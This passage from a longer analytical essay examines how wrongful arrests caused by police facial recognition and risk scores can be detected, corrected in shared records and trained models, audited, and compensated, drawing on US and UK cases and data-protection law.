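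The Canadian questions of 2025 address this kind of error by asking departments to rate the impact on people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. Separate questions about the two groups would be better, because a single answer can hide a difference between them. A domestic-violence score, for example, might have a moderate impact on someone it wrongly includes and a very high impact on someone it overlooks.

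The police have a good case for erring on the side of action when a high score leads to a phone call or a visit, but a much weaker one when it leads to an arrest. An innocent man who is ordered to leave his home and children could lose much of what Richardson says he lost.

### Acting first and correcting later

It is reasonable to argue that the police can check less carefully when they can correct mistakes later. Checks take time and money, and some guilty people escape while officers carry them out. Preventing a mistake is also worth less if it is easy to undo. On this view, where correction is easy, the police should act first and focus on correcting errors.

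Canada's rules partly follow this reasoning. An earlier edition of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* let systems at the two lower impact levels make decisions without direct human involvement, but required a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept this division and proposed that humans should be able to override the system at every level.

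The argument can be put as a formula. Let *q* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that a check would catch, *R* the harm that remains after an error has run its course, and *c* the cost of the check, including the risk that a guilty suspect gets away. A check is worth making when

*q* × *s* × *R* > *c*.

In the earlier example, the top candidate in a face search is the wrong person 60% of the time. Suppose a phone call to the candidate's employer catches 80% of these errors and costs half a unit. If the police always corrected a wrongful arrest within ten minutes, the call would avoid 0.48 units of harm on average, slightly less than its cost. If they took a day, it would avoid 0.84 units, and if they took 86 days, about 31. These figures exclude what the authorities spend on putting things right, and including it would make the call more worthwhile in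 each case.

The argument therefore depends on early detection, and the police often detect errors late. Someone in jail cannot easily collect timesheets, and detectives who think they have the right person have little reason to collect them. Fargo police did not interview Angela Lipps until 158 days after her arrest. Weaker checks also slow correction, because the same staff have more errors to fix. A unit that can investigate 10 complaints a week keeps up when 8 arrive. If weaker checks raise that number to 12, the backlog grows by two a week, and after a year a new complaint waits about ten weeks.

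The effects of a wrong decision also spread until it is corrected. A wrong arrest may enter the files of the local police, the jail, the court, the police in another state and a commercial background-check company, and each copy needs its own correction. If there are ten copies and each correction succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 60%.

Correcting a wrong decision doesn't return lost time, even when the correction is prompt and complete. Money may help Richardson find another home, but he has still spent 86 days in jail. Counting his case as reversible because he is now free ignores the harm of those days.

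These objections have much less force when the measure is brief and waiting could do permanent harm. Suppose a number-plate reader reports a car that a child's kidnapper used an hour ago. If officers wait for someone to verify the plate, the car may be gone. If they stop it calmly and ask to look inside, an innocent family loses five minutes. The officers discover the mistake as soon as they see that the child isn't there, and it won't spread if they keep no record linking the family to the crime. Even if nine out of ten such alerts are wrong, most people would accept nine families losing five minutes each for every correct alert.

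This justifies only the five-minute stop. If the officers approach with guns drawn, the immediate harm is no longer small, and if they take the driver into custody, the harm accumulates. They should need better evidence for each step that makes the measure longer or harder to undo, and the measure should end unless someone supplies that evidence. Under this rule, someone in Jacksonville would have had to phone Richardson's employer before deputies brought him to Florida.

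## How wrong records and flags are removed

Police share records widely, and whoever corrects one copy after a wrongful arrest often doesn't know where the others are. This can make records hard to clear, even though changing a file takes minutes and should be easier than winning back a job or a home. After Florida prosecutors dropped the case against Robert Dillon, whom police had arrested over a false face match, his booking photograph stayed on a county website until a television reporter took up his case.

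### One wrong entry and its copies

If a detective wrongly names a man as a burglary suspect because of a face match, the record can end up in at least seven places.

| Copy | Who can correct it | Would they learn that it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Local case file | The investigating force | Yes, usually when the case collapses |
| National database | Normally the force that sent the entry | Only if whoever closes the case remembers the database |
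| Watchlist download | The team running the cameras | Yes, if it rebuilds the list from a corrected source |
| Partner agencies, such as other forces | Each agency, for its own copy | Only if somebody tells them |
| Supplier's servers | The supplier, on the force's instructions | Only if the force asks for the change |
| News and mugshot sites | The publisher | Usually only if the man writes to them |
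| Data used to train a model | The developer | Hardly ever |

Only in the first row does the news reach the right people without anyone having to pass it on.

The Metropolitan Police compile a new watchlist for each live deployment, so correcting the database also corrects later watchlists. If staff correct only the watchlist, the error returns with the next download. A supplier that restores files from a backup after a crash will also restore any errors removed since the backup was made, unless it keeps a record of deletions and applies them again.

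One shared database is easier to correct than many separate ones. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs the Florida face database that returned Dillon's picture. More than 260 agencies could search it at its peak in 2021, according to Wired figures cited in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. The office can remove a picture for all of them at once, but it can't recall the candidate lists that detectives have already saved.

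Police mostly cannot make newspapers remove reports. A report that officers arrested a man remains true after they release him, so the newspaper may do no more than add a line saying that prosecutors dropped the case. Florida requires businesses that publish booking photographs to remove them free of charge on written request, which helps people who know which sites have their photograph.

### Correcting, deleting, sealing and marking

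If the burglary file reads "suspect: Mr A, identified by facial recognition", the police can *correct* the entry by changing it to state that the software wrongly identified Mr A and that he was at work at the time. They can also *delete* the entry, or *seal* it by keeping it but closing it to almost everyone. If they *mark it as disputed*, they leave it in use with a warning that Mr A contests it.

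Most innocent people want their records deleted, and this is the right remedy for a photograph in a face database. Deleting information from the case file, however, can harm them. A detective who reopens the burglary next year may search with the same picture, match it to Mr A again and arrest him, because there is no record that a colleague has already ruled him out. Mr A may also need the file to sue, and a look-back review (a re-examination of past cases after a fault is found) would have nothing to examine.

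The police can keep the evidence without continuing to treat Mr A as a suspect. They should remove his picture from the searchable database and his name from the list of suspects. A separate log, open only to auditors, courts and Mr A himself, can hold the picture searched, the candidates and their scores, the officer's decision and the reason for withdrawing it. The file should carry a short note that he has been ruled out. The log is still personal data about an innocent man, so it needs an expiry date, preferably after the time limit for a lawsuit.

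Marking an entry as disputed is the weakest of the four remedies, because someone who reads "disputed" beside an allegation of child luring will probably remember the allegation. The label makes sense for the few days the police spend checking who is right.

### The duty to tell recipients

Article 16 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. The police must erase data that they hold unlawfully. Instead of erasing data, they keep it but restrict its use if the person disputes its accuracy and nobody can establish the truth, or if the police need it as evidence. This allows them to take a record out of circulation while preserving proof of a mistake.

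"Inaccurate" is harder to apply to a system's output than to a date of birth. That the system returned Mr A as its top candidate remains true even after everyone agrees that he is innocent. Similarly, under the directive's preamble, nobody may use the right to correction to rewrite a witness's testimony. A fair reading is that the force should keep the log of the search but remove the conclusion that Mr A is a suspect. Article 7 supports this reading because it requires authorities to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible. A force could still stretch the point about accuracy into a reason to change nothing.

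Under Article 7(3), if the police discover that they have sent out incorrect data, they must notify the recipients without delay, whether or not the person concerned has complained. The recipients must then correct their copies, erase them or restrict their use. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 contains much the same rules.

This is a good rule, but a force can notify only the recipients it knows about. Article 25 requires automated systems to log disclosures, including the recipient's identity as far as possible, but such a log won't show that an officer read the name out over the phone. The person concerned can't help identify the missing recipients if he has never heard of the record, and the police may refuse to confirm that it exists if an answer would harm an investigation. He can then ask the data protection regulator to check for him, but he may learn only that it has checked.

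### Robert Dillon's photographs

Dillon spent one night in jail in August 2024. The state attorney dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest by the dates in his complaint (the complaint gives the figure as 69). Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year, and he needed the ACLU's help, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026).

*Expungement* is the American term for removing an arrest or conviction from someone's official record. In Florida, a person usually gets a certificate of eligibility from the state's law enforcement department and then petitions a court. If the judge agrees, other criminal justice agencies must destroy their copies of the record, but the department keeps a confidential one. The person can then lawfully deny the arrest in most settings, though not when applying for certain jobs, such as those with the police. Florida also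 has an administrative process for expunging arrests made unlawfully or by mistake.

None of this fully removed Dillon's photograph from the internet. The ACLU alleges on his behalf that no agency involved in the arrest took it down unprompted, and it was still on third-party sites after the reporter intervened. Dillon, a self-employed crabber, says he couldn't work for about a month, partly because the picture was public, and fell behind on his rent. People in his community still ask him about the accusation. No court has tested these claims, but they are plausible for a man publicly accused of trying to lure a child.

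Expungement probably also missed the picture that caused the false match. Dillon's lawyers say that a Lee County deputy identified him through a face search while investigating an altercation at a bar in April 2023. The Jacksonville Beach match came that December. Both searches came before his 2024 arrest, so the software must have compared the suspect with an older photograph of Dillon. Deleting the 2024 mugshot would not remove that photograph. The database also contains driving-licence pictures, which are unrelated to arrests. His lawyers believe that his photographs are still in it and that he has no way to opt out.

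The Pinellas sheriff's office replies that its training states that a search result is never a "match", and that any officer who treats one as grounds for arrest is solely liable. Even if the office is right about the arrest, that doesn't justify keeping an innocent man's picture in every future search. Dillon is asking for damages and changes in police policy, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*.

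### Alvi Choudhury's first mugshot

In England, a custody photograph that police kept after a wrongful arrest appears to have led to a second one. In 2021 Alvi Choudhury, then a student in Portsmouth, was attacked on a night out, and the police arrested him. They released him and took no further action, but kept his photograph. On 8 January 2026 officers came to his home in Southampton, handcuffed him and held him for almost ten hours over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. He had never been to Milton Keynes, and offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day.

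Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police compared footage of the burglar with the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million custody images, and that the software returned Choudhury. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had no beard. The force apologised for his distress but denies that the arrest was unlawful. It says officers relied on their own visual comparison after the software's match. But that comparison adds little to the match, because the software had already chosen Choudhury for his resemblance to the burglar.

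The same force told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Home Office research had found that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives for 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white ones. If that holds in practice, an old photograph puts him at much greater risk of a false match than a white man arrested on the same night.

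By his account in LADbible, the police deleted his DNA after the first arrest but kept his picture. When the police arrest someone for a minor offence and no conviction follows, they must destroy the DNA and fingerprints. If the offence is serious but never leads to a charge, deletion is also automatic unless the police get special permission. If the person is charged but not convicted, the usual limit is three years. Custody photographs have no such statutory limits. In *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*, Gould (2026) attributes the gap to Parliament's failure to foresee in 2012 that software would soon search photographs much as it searched fingerprints.

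Gould, Choudhury's solicitor, argues that the 2026 arrest would never have happened if his client had known to ask for deletion in 2021. This is hard to dispute, since nothing else linked Choudhury to the burglary. But the search would then presumably have ranked another lookalike first, and the same officers might have arrested that person instead, because deleting a photograph protects the person in it without improving the investigation.

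The police have two custody images of Choudhury, because they took another during the second arrest. He can apply to have both deleted. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* reports that he is also claiming damages for false imprisonment and breach of data protection law, among other things. The photographs may be evidence for that claim, so the sensible course is to remove both from the searchable database at once and let the lawyers keep copies.

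### Why innocent people have to ask

In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping unconvicted people's custody images was unlawful, as the Home Office's *Custody Image Review* (2017) acknowledges. In response, the review gave anyone not convicted of the offence the right to ask the force that took the picture to delete it. The force should do so unless it has an exceptional reason to keep the picture, or a highly exceptional one if the person was under 18. The application can be a short email giving the person's details and the outcome of the arrest. The review also recommended that forces check all their custody images at set intervals.

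The arrest record is stored on a different system from the photograph, the Police National Computer. Deleting it early requires a separate application, and mistaken identity and a proven alibi are recognised grounds. Someone in Choudhury's position could get the photograph deleted and still have the arrest on file.

The government did not order automatic deletion because the national database doesn't link custody images to individual crime records. Staff would have had to work out which of the people pictured had been convicted, which the government expected to take a lot of time and money, according to Biometric Update's *UK police told to remove images of innocent people from police database*. That difficulty was real, but the chosen solution relies on people to request deletion themselves, and most of them don't know they have that right. Their images stay in every search until they are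 deleted.

Progress since then has been slow. Computer Weekly reports that the then biometrics commissioner estimated in February 2023 that the database held "probably several million" images unlawfully. Merseyside Police have held back from using facial recognition partly because they have some 300,000 mugshots overdue for deletion. That figure comes from the force's own assessment, which Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* cites via the Liverpool Echo. If Merseyside can count its overdue images, it can presumably identify most of them, so the missing link in the national database is a weaker excuse than it was in 2017.

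In November 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that some images that forces should have deleted were still available for face searches (*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). A force may not notice such a lapse for years. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, 22 forces sent incomplete reports on their face-search audits or failed to report at all, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

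British police run about 25,000 searches of the national database a month, or 300,000 a year. If half of them rank an innocent person first, and each of the 19 million images is equally likely to be that person's, a given image has roughly a 0.8% chance of being wrongly ranked first in a year (150,000 / 19 million), and an over 3% chance in four years. Most of those results would have no further consequences, and real risks vary with a person's looks and race. Still, on these assumptions, if 3 million images are held unlawfully, one of them would be wrongly ranked first in roughly 24,000 searches a year.

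Police can justify keeping some custody images of people released without charge. Some of those people did commit the crime or will commit another, and the images also help to identify missing people and the dead. It is much harder to justify keeping the picture of a man who was arrested after being attacked, given that the police had to delete his DNA, which could serve the same purposes.

The rules may change. In *Police Custody*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister promises a legal framework that will cover how long police may keep biometric data (Jones, 2026). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Critics say the government has yet to specify how long police may keep photographs. The most useful provision would give photographs the same deletion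 dates as DNA and require police to delete a person's face template along with the picture, since a leftover template could still produce a match.

### When others have acted on a flag

A *flag* is a mark put on a record so that people will treat someone differently, such as an entry on a list of likely offenders. Removing a flag can be harder than removing a photograph, because police may share the flag so that others will act on it.

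Suppose a force wrongly lists a 15-year-old as likely to commit violence and tells his school and the family's landlord. The school supervises him closely, and the landlord turns down the family's request to move to a bigger flat. Six months later the force takes him off the list. If it follows Article 7(3), it tells the school and the landlord about the mistake, and they correct their files. But the article doesn't require the landlord to reconsider the family's request.

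The school may also have created its own records. A boy under close watch gets detentions for things that teachers overlook in others. If he gets four, the school's file will appear to confirm the flag, even though the file wouldn't exist without the flag. A police analyst who later asks the school for information could put him back on the list in good faith. The same circularity arises when police build a line-up around a face match.

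A useful notice would therefore state that the police should never have listed the boy. Recipients told only that his name was removed could equally assume that he had been dangerous and has calmed down. The notice would also include a request for each recipient to list the decisions it made because of the flag, reconsider them and reply by a set date. The force should send the notice to everyone in its disclosure log and give the family a copy to show anyone the force missed.

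Even a perfect notice reaches only those who hold the record. Choudhury sometimes needs security clearance to work for government clients, and has to answer questions about past arrests. If the police deleted their file, the truthful answer would still be that they have arrested him twice.

### What a trained model keeps

Deleting a picture and its template from a face database works immediately, because the software can return only faces that are stored there. A developer trains a model, however, by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its outputs, to fit a large set of examples. The trained model then runs without the examples, so deleting one doesn't change the model until somebody recalculates the parameters.

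The simplest risk score is an average. Suppose police records show that 30 out of 100 people with a certain history were arrested again within a year, so the software gives everyone with that history a risk of 30%. Ten of the 30 arrests then turn out to be mistakes. If the force deletes those ten people's records but doesn't recalculate, the score stays at 30%. If it deletes them and recalculates, the score becomes 20 out of 90, or 22.2%. If it corrects the records to show that the ten had no valid arrest, and recalculates, the score becomes 20 out of 100, or 20%. Correction gives the better answer here because deletion leaves out ten people who should count as not rearrested.

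*Retraining* means training the model again from scratch on the corrected data, which completely removes the wrong records' direct influence. Many police risk tools are regression models, which may take only seconds to retrain. Retraining a large neural network can take weeks and cost a great deal, so developers are reluctant to do it for one person.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed to delete a record by splitting the data in advance into, say, 20 parts, training a small model on each and combining the models' outputs. Removing one record then means retraining one small model, about a twentieth of the work. The benefit shrinks as requests accumulate, because 20 deletions scattered at random would affect about 13 of the 20 parts on average. Small models trained on less data also tend to be less accurate.

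*Approximate* methods adjust the existing parameters instead, aiming for the values that retraining would have produced. Let *θ* be the current parameters, *ℓ* the model's error on the record to be removed, and *H* a matrix describing how sharply the total error on the remaining records curves around *θ*. A common adjustment is

*θ*(new) = *θ* + *H*⁻¹∇*ℓ*,

where ∇*ℓ* is the direction in which the error on the removed record rises fastest. Training had pulled the parameters towards fitting that record, and the adjustment undoes the pull. For ordinary linear regression the result is exact. For a neural network it is only an estimate, and the error can grow as deletions accumulate.

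It is hard to prove that an approximate removal has worked. The surest test compares the adjusted model with one retrained without the record, but the method was meant to avoid that retraining. Testers can instead check whether the model's outputs still show that the record was in its training data, but a model that passes one such test may fail a better one.

When a single record is wrong, retraining the model is usually the lowest priority. One arrest among a million training examples hardly changes a risk score, and the person arrested gains far more from being taken off the watchlist. Retraining is worthwhile when many records are wrong in the same direction, for example because one district's officers made hundreds of bad arrests. The developer should then retrain the model on corrected data if the cost is bearable, as it will be for most risk scores. The police must also recalculate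 the scores already in people's files, because retraining doesn't change scores that the old model produced.

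## How past errors are found and compensated

Someone has to discover that the data are wrong before anyone can correct a file or retrain a model. The police often learn of an error only because the person they arrested keeps insisting that they made one.

### How errors come to light

An alibi is the most direct way to show that a past match was wrong. Police in Bloomington, Minnesota, had Kylese Perryman arrested in 2021 over a robbery and carjacking. His lawyers blame a faulty face match. A home camera had recorded him at a party at the time, and he has tattoos, while the suspect in the shop footage had none. He still spent five days in jail and 30 on home monitoring, and it took 52 days for the charges to be dropped, according to CBS News' *Bloomington settles lawsuit with man wrongfully arrested due to facial recognition technology*.

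A defence lawyer can ask the prosecution how the police came to suspect the client, and anyone can file a complaint. A lawsuit is slower, but it lets lawyers demand documents and question officers under oath. An audit is the only method that doesn't require the arrested person to act.

A police force can also discover an error and not disclose it. After Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno, a city prosecutor could not confirm that he was the banned man the casino's software had matched him with, and passed the case to a detective, Monique Sheahan. She watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Her superiors then ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful, according to court records described by Biometric Update. Her conclusion became public because Killinger sued.

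All of these methods work badly when the file doesn't mention the software. In December 2019 and January 2020, someone withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at bank branches in three Maryland counties. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland.

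According to Yu and Wessler's ACLU article, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, the investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition had identified Williams, but did not say who had run the search or how. The other two forces heard only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery case. To them, the software result looked like an identification by a person, backed by another force's suspicion. Montgomery police knew about the software but did not mention it when they sought charges, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘That wasn’t me’*.

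Security staff at a military base detained a woman in June 2021, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. She did not learn about the face search for years. By then, the ACLU says, the three-year limit for suing had passed.

Her alibi could have shown that she was innocent, but not that the error came from a face search by a stranger on an email list, so nobody had a reason to ask whom else that stranger had named. A defence lawyer who doesn't know there was a search won't request the candidate list. Anyone who files a complaint will accuse the detective of carelessness, and an auditor checking files for face searches will miss the case. Police may leave some searches out of the files deliberately. Nate Freed Wessler of the ACLU says that police sometimes avoid making notes about their use of AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy.

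A guilty plea from an innocent person hides the error even more thoroughly, because the face search then looks like a success. Phil Mayor, a lawyer for the ACLU, told Insurance Journal (2024) that people charged after a face search and a line-up are often under heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. Kimberlee Williams had old convictions for writing bad cheques, so a guilty plea from her would not have seemed surprising.

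### At least 16 wrongful arrests

The number of Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a face search has grown. The ACLU knew of at least seven in 2024, and a Washington Post investigation summarised in OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) found at least eight. The ACLU's count had reached 15 by June 2026, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The highest published figure is at least 16, which Attack of the Fanboy attributes to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group. The article doesn't name the 16 people.

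The ACLU's count is easier to check. Yu and Wessler name the first 14 people and give the police force and date for each. They count people "publicly known" to have been wrongfully arrested because US police relied on an erroneous result, even if the police didn't run the search themselves. Killinger therefore counts, although the software belonged to a casino. The rule excludes Shaun Thompson because he was stopped in London and never arrested. According to Reason, Jalil Richardson is the fifteenth.

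The same rule seems to give a higher number than anyone has published. Neither Perryman nor Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky prosecutors cleared in 2025, is on the list of 14. If both men's accounts are right, the total is at least 17. The supermarket manager in Jacksonville would make 18, but a strict count would leave him out because the software correctly identified him in the photographs, which a sex offender had stolen. A strict count might also have to leave out Angela Lipps if the forged identity card carried her real picture.

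The count is a minimum because it includes only errors that became public. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021 and joined the list in 2026. If each wrongful arrest has a probability *p* of becoming known, then

likely total = known arrests / *p*.

With 17 known arrests, the likely total is 34 if half of all such arrests come to light, 170 if a tenth do and 1,700 if a hundredth do. Nobody knows this share, *p*, but it is probably higher for people who live hundreds of miles from the crime, as several on the list did, because their innocence is easier to prove.

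The count doesn't give an error rate either, because that would require the number of arrests made after face searches. Even Detroit, which has published its search figures for years, doesn't know that number. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) gives 102 searches and 40 possible matches for 2023, and 27 searches and 15 possible matches for 2024. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists crimes, leads and breaches of policy. But the department told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how often a face search had led to an arrest or a conviction. Detroit has three known wrongful arrests. If 30 arrests followed face searches, at least 10% were wrongful, and if 300 did, at least 1% were.

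The Reno casino also lacked a proper log of its system's false alerts. Its security director testified that about 10% of alerts were false, while a former guard swore that up to half were false during his shifts. With a proper log, the casino could quickly check both figures.

### What to record

To reconstruct a decision years later, a reviewer needs to know what the software returned and what people did with it.

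| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Searched image, before and after editing | Was it clear enough, and did it show the offender at all? |
| Software and version | Did a fault found later affect this search? |
| Threshold | Would the usual setting have returned this person? |
| Full candidate list, with ranks and scores | Who else looked similar, and did anyone rule them out? |
| Reviewer's judgment, name and time | Did a person compare the faces, and what did they conclude? |
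| Later evidence, for and against | Did anything independent support the arrest? |
| Everyone who received the result | Who has to hear that it was wrong? |

The force should store the list itself, because repeating the search later may not reproduce it. By then the supplier may have updated the software, and the database will have gained and lost photographs.

Detroit's forms come fairly close to this standard. They are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), which contains the city's settlement with Robert Williams, another man wrongly arrested after a face search. Examiners must keep the original picture and the one they searched, note any editing, and name the two examiners and the supervisor who approved the lead. They also record how many other pictures of the candidate are in the database,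 and their dates. This is useful because a match to one old photograph is less convincing if the software passed over four newer ones of the same man. However, the form has no field for the software's version or the threshold, and it records how many candidates the search returned but not who they were.

The storage rule is the weakest. Detroit must keep its audit trail for at least one year, but Kimberlee Williams needed almost five years to find out what had happened to her.

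### Telling the person and the defence

A log is of little use to people who don't know that it exists. When a case ends, the police should write to anyone they arrested after a face search to tell them about the search and how to get the record of it. They can delay the letter if it would harm a live investigation. The letter should also give the time limit for suing, and legislators could start that limit on the day the letter arrives, so that a force gains nothing by not sending it.

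Defendants need the information sooner. The Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused. A list of nine other people who resemble the robber arguably qualifies, but prosecutors first decide what is favourable, and they can't hand over a list that the police never mentioned to them.

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ruled that a man charged with robbery was entitled to details of the facial recognition search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates. The court reasoned that the defence could not test the search without these details.

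Detroit's policy requires investigators to attach the face search report to any request for a warrant against the person named in the report. If prosecutors file charges, the investigator must give them the report even if the search was used only early in the case. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reported that police and prosecutors must also inform defence lawyers. But the policy requires police to give the report only to the county prosecutor's office, which was not a party to the lawsuit.

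None of these rules would have been enough to help Kimberlee Williams in the two counties where police had never heard about the software. When a bank or shop gives police a name, the detective should ask how the business got it and record the answer.

### Detroit's look-back review

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft from a shop. A face search had returned his picture, and a shop employee who had seen only the surveillance video then picked him out of six photographs. His settlement with the city in June 2024 bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-search match and a line-up. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has since enacted a similar rule.

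The settlement also gave the police department's Civil Rights Division 180 days to review every past case in which a face search had produced a lead that was followed by an arrest or a warrant. The review was to start from a log of searches kept since 22 February 2017 and cover arrests and warrants up to 10 August 2023. For each case, the auditors had to record whether there had been a line-up and what independent evidence supported the arrest. If they found no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

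The auditors' job was manageable. About 60% of the 115 requests in 2020, or 69, gave a possible match, and there were 40 possible matches in 2023. If the other years were similar, the auditors had roughly 350 leads, or about 14 a week, and fewer if many of them led to no arrest. They could do this only because the department had kept its log. If the log had gone back just one year, it would have covered only the last six weeks of the almost six and a half years under review.

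The audit was due in December 2024. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that it was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of its findings. So it is not publicly known how many arrests were unsupported or whether a court has reopened any case. The settlement didn't require the department to publish the results.

It also didn't require anyone to tell the people concerned. The ACLU (2024) noted only that prosecutors may pass the findings to defence lawyers. A man who pleaded guilty in 2019 after a bad match therefore depends on the police to class his arrest as unsupported and on the prosecutor to contact him. Both have reasons to be slow, so an outside auditor would be better placed to make these judgements, and should start with people still in prison.

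An auditor could find some errors quickly by looking for contradictions in the file, such as a mismatch in height. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over public lewdness. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he told The Chief that the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*).

Other cities will need reviews of this kind even if they give up the technology. Police in Milwaukee no longer use face recognition, but cases that involved it are still in the courts, according to *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice* (Blake, 2026).

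### Suing for damages

In the United States, a person wrongly arrested after a face search can sue the officer and the city under federal civil rights law and add claims under state law. Robert Dillon is suing the police who obtained the warrant, the sheriff's office whose employee ran the search, the sheriff's office that runs the database, and individual officers. Killinger also sued the casino.

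A person suing an officer over an arrest mainly has to prove that there was no probable cause, or that the officer misled the judge who approved it. Even then, qualified immunity protects the officer unless the law was already clear. Courts may decide that the law wasn't clear without ruling on whether the officer broke it, so the next officer can make the same argument. The early ruling against the detective in Osorio's case shows that the protection has limits.

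Cities don't have the qualified immunity that protects officers, but they aren't automatically liable for what their officers do. A person suing a city has to show that a policy, a custom or a failure to train caused the violation. Killinger's lawyers have asked the judge to hold Reno liable on that basis without a trial. An innocent person can lose the claim against the officer because the law was unclear, and the claim against the city because the arrest was one detective's mistake. Having many defendants doesn't necessarily help, since each can blame the others. Biometric Update reports that, in Dillon's case, the Pinellas sheriff's office calls such arrests "a people problem".

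Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000, ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reported. According to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*, he sued in April 2021 and the city council approved the money in May 2024, more than four years after his arrest. Bloomington also settled with Perryman, but CBS News did not learn how much it paid him. The ACLU of Maryland knew of at least six such lawsuits, pending or settled, in 2024. These are too few cases to show how much people are usually paid for a wrongful arrest, and they omit everyone who never sued.

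### Paying without proof of fault

The alternative is automatic compensation, under which the state pays a fixed sum to anyone detained on a false match, whether or not an officer did anything wrong. Germany has a similar scheme for wrongful detention in general. In 2020, a law set the rate at €75 a day, on top of proven financial losses. At that rate, Richardson would have received €6,450 for his 86 days in detention, plus his lost wages.

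The main argument for automatic payments is that they would reach more wrongly jailed people sooner. Suppose 100 people are wrongly jailed and ten of them win $300,000 each after four years. The same $3 million could pay all 100 of them $30,000 within weeks, with less going to lawyers. An innocent person's losses are the same however careful the officer was. Automatic payments would also give a force a reason to check. If each wrongful arrest cost it $5,000, the phone call to a candidate's employer in the earlier example would save it $2,400 on average (0.6 × 0.8 × $5,000).

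One argument for requiring proof of fault is that lawsuits bring out facts, including the order to Detective Sheahan, and can change how the police work. Robert Williams, for example, won new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. If a force can close each case with a small payment, it may find that cheaper than reform.

It is also hard to decide who should qualify for compensation. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Lipps without fully clearing her, so a scheme that required proof of innocence might still not have paid her. A scheme that paid everyone whose charges were dropped would pay some guilty people. One limited to false matches would exclude the supermarket manager, whose match was correct.

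The most serious objection to making compensation depend on the use of AI is that it gives police forces a reason to hide that use. Montgomery police left the face search out of their charging papers even though they had no money at stake. The remedy is to pay anyone jailed through mistaken identity, whether the mistake came from software, a witness or a detective. This is also fairer, because a day in jail is the same loss whether software or a person picked the wrong face.

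The state could combine the two systems by automatically paying a modest daily sum and still letting the person sue for the rest, with the first payment deducted from any award. Some of the money should be available on the day of release. When Kimberlee Williams left jail in Maryland in mid-December, she had no phone or money and was halfway across the country from home.
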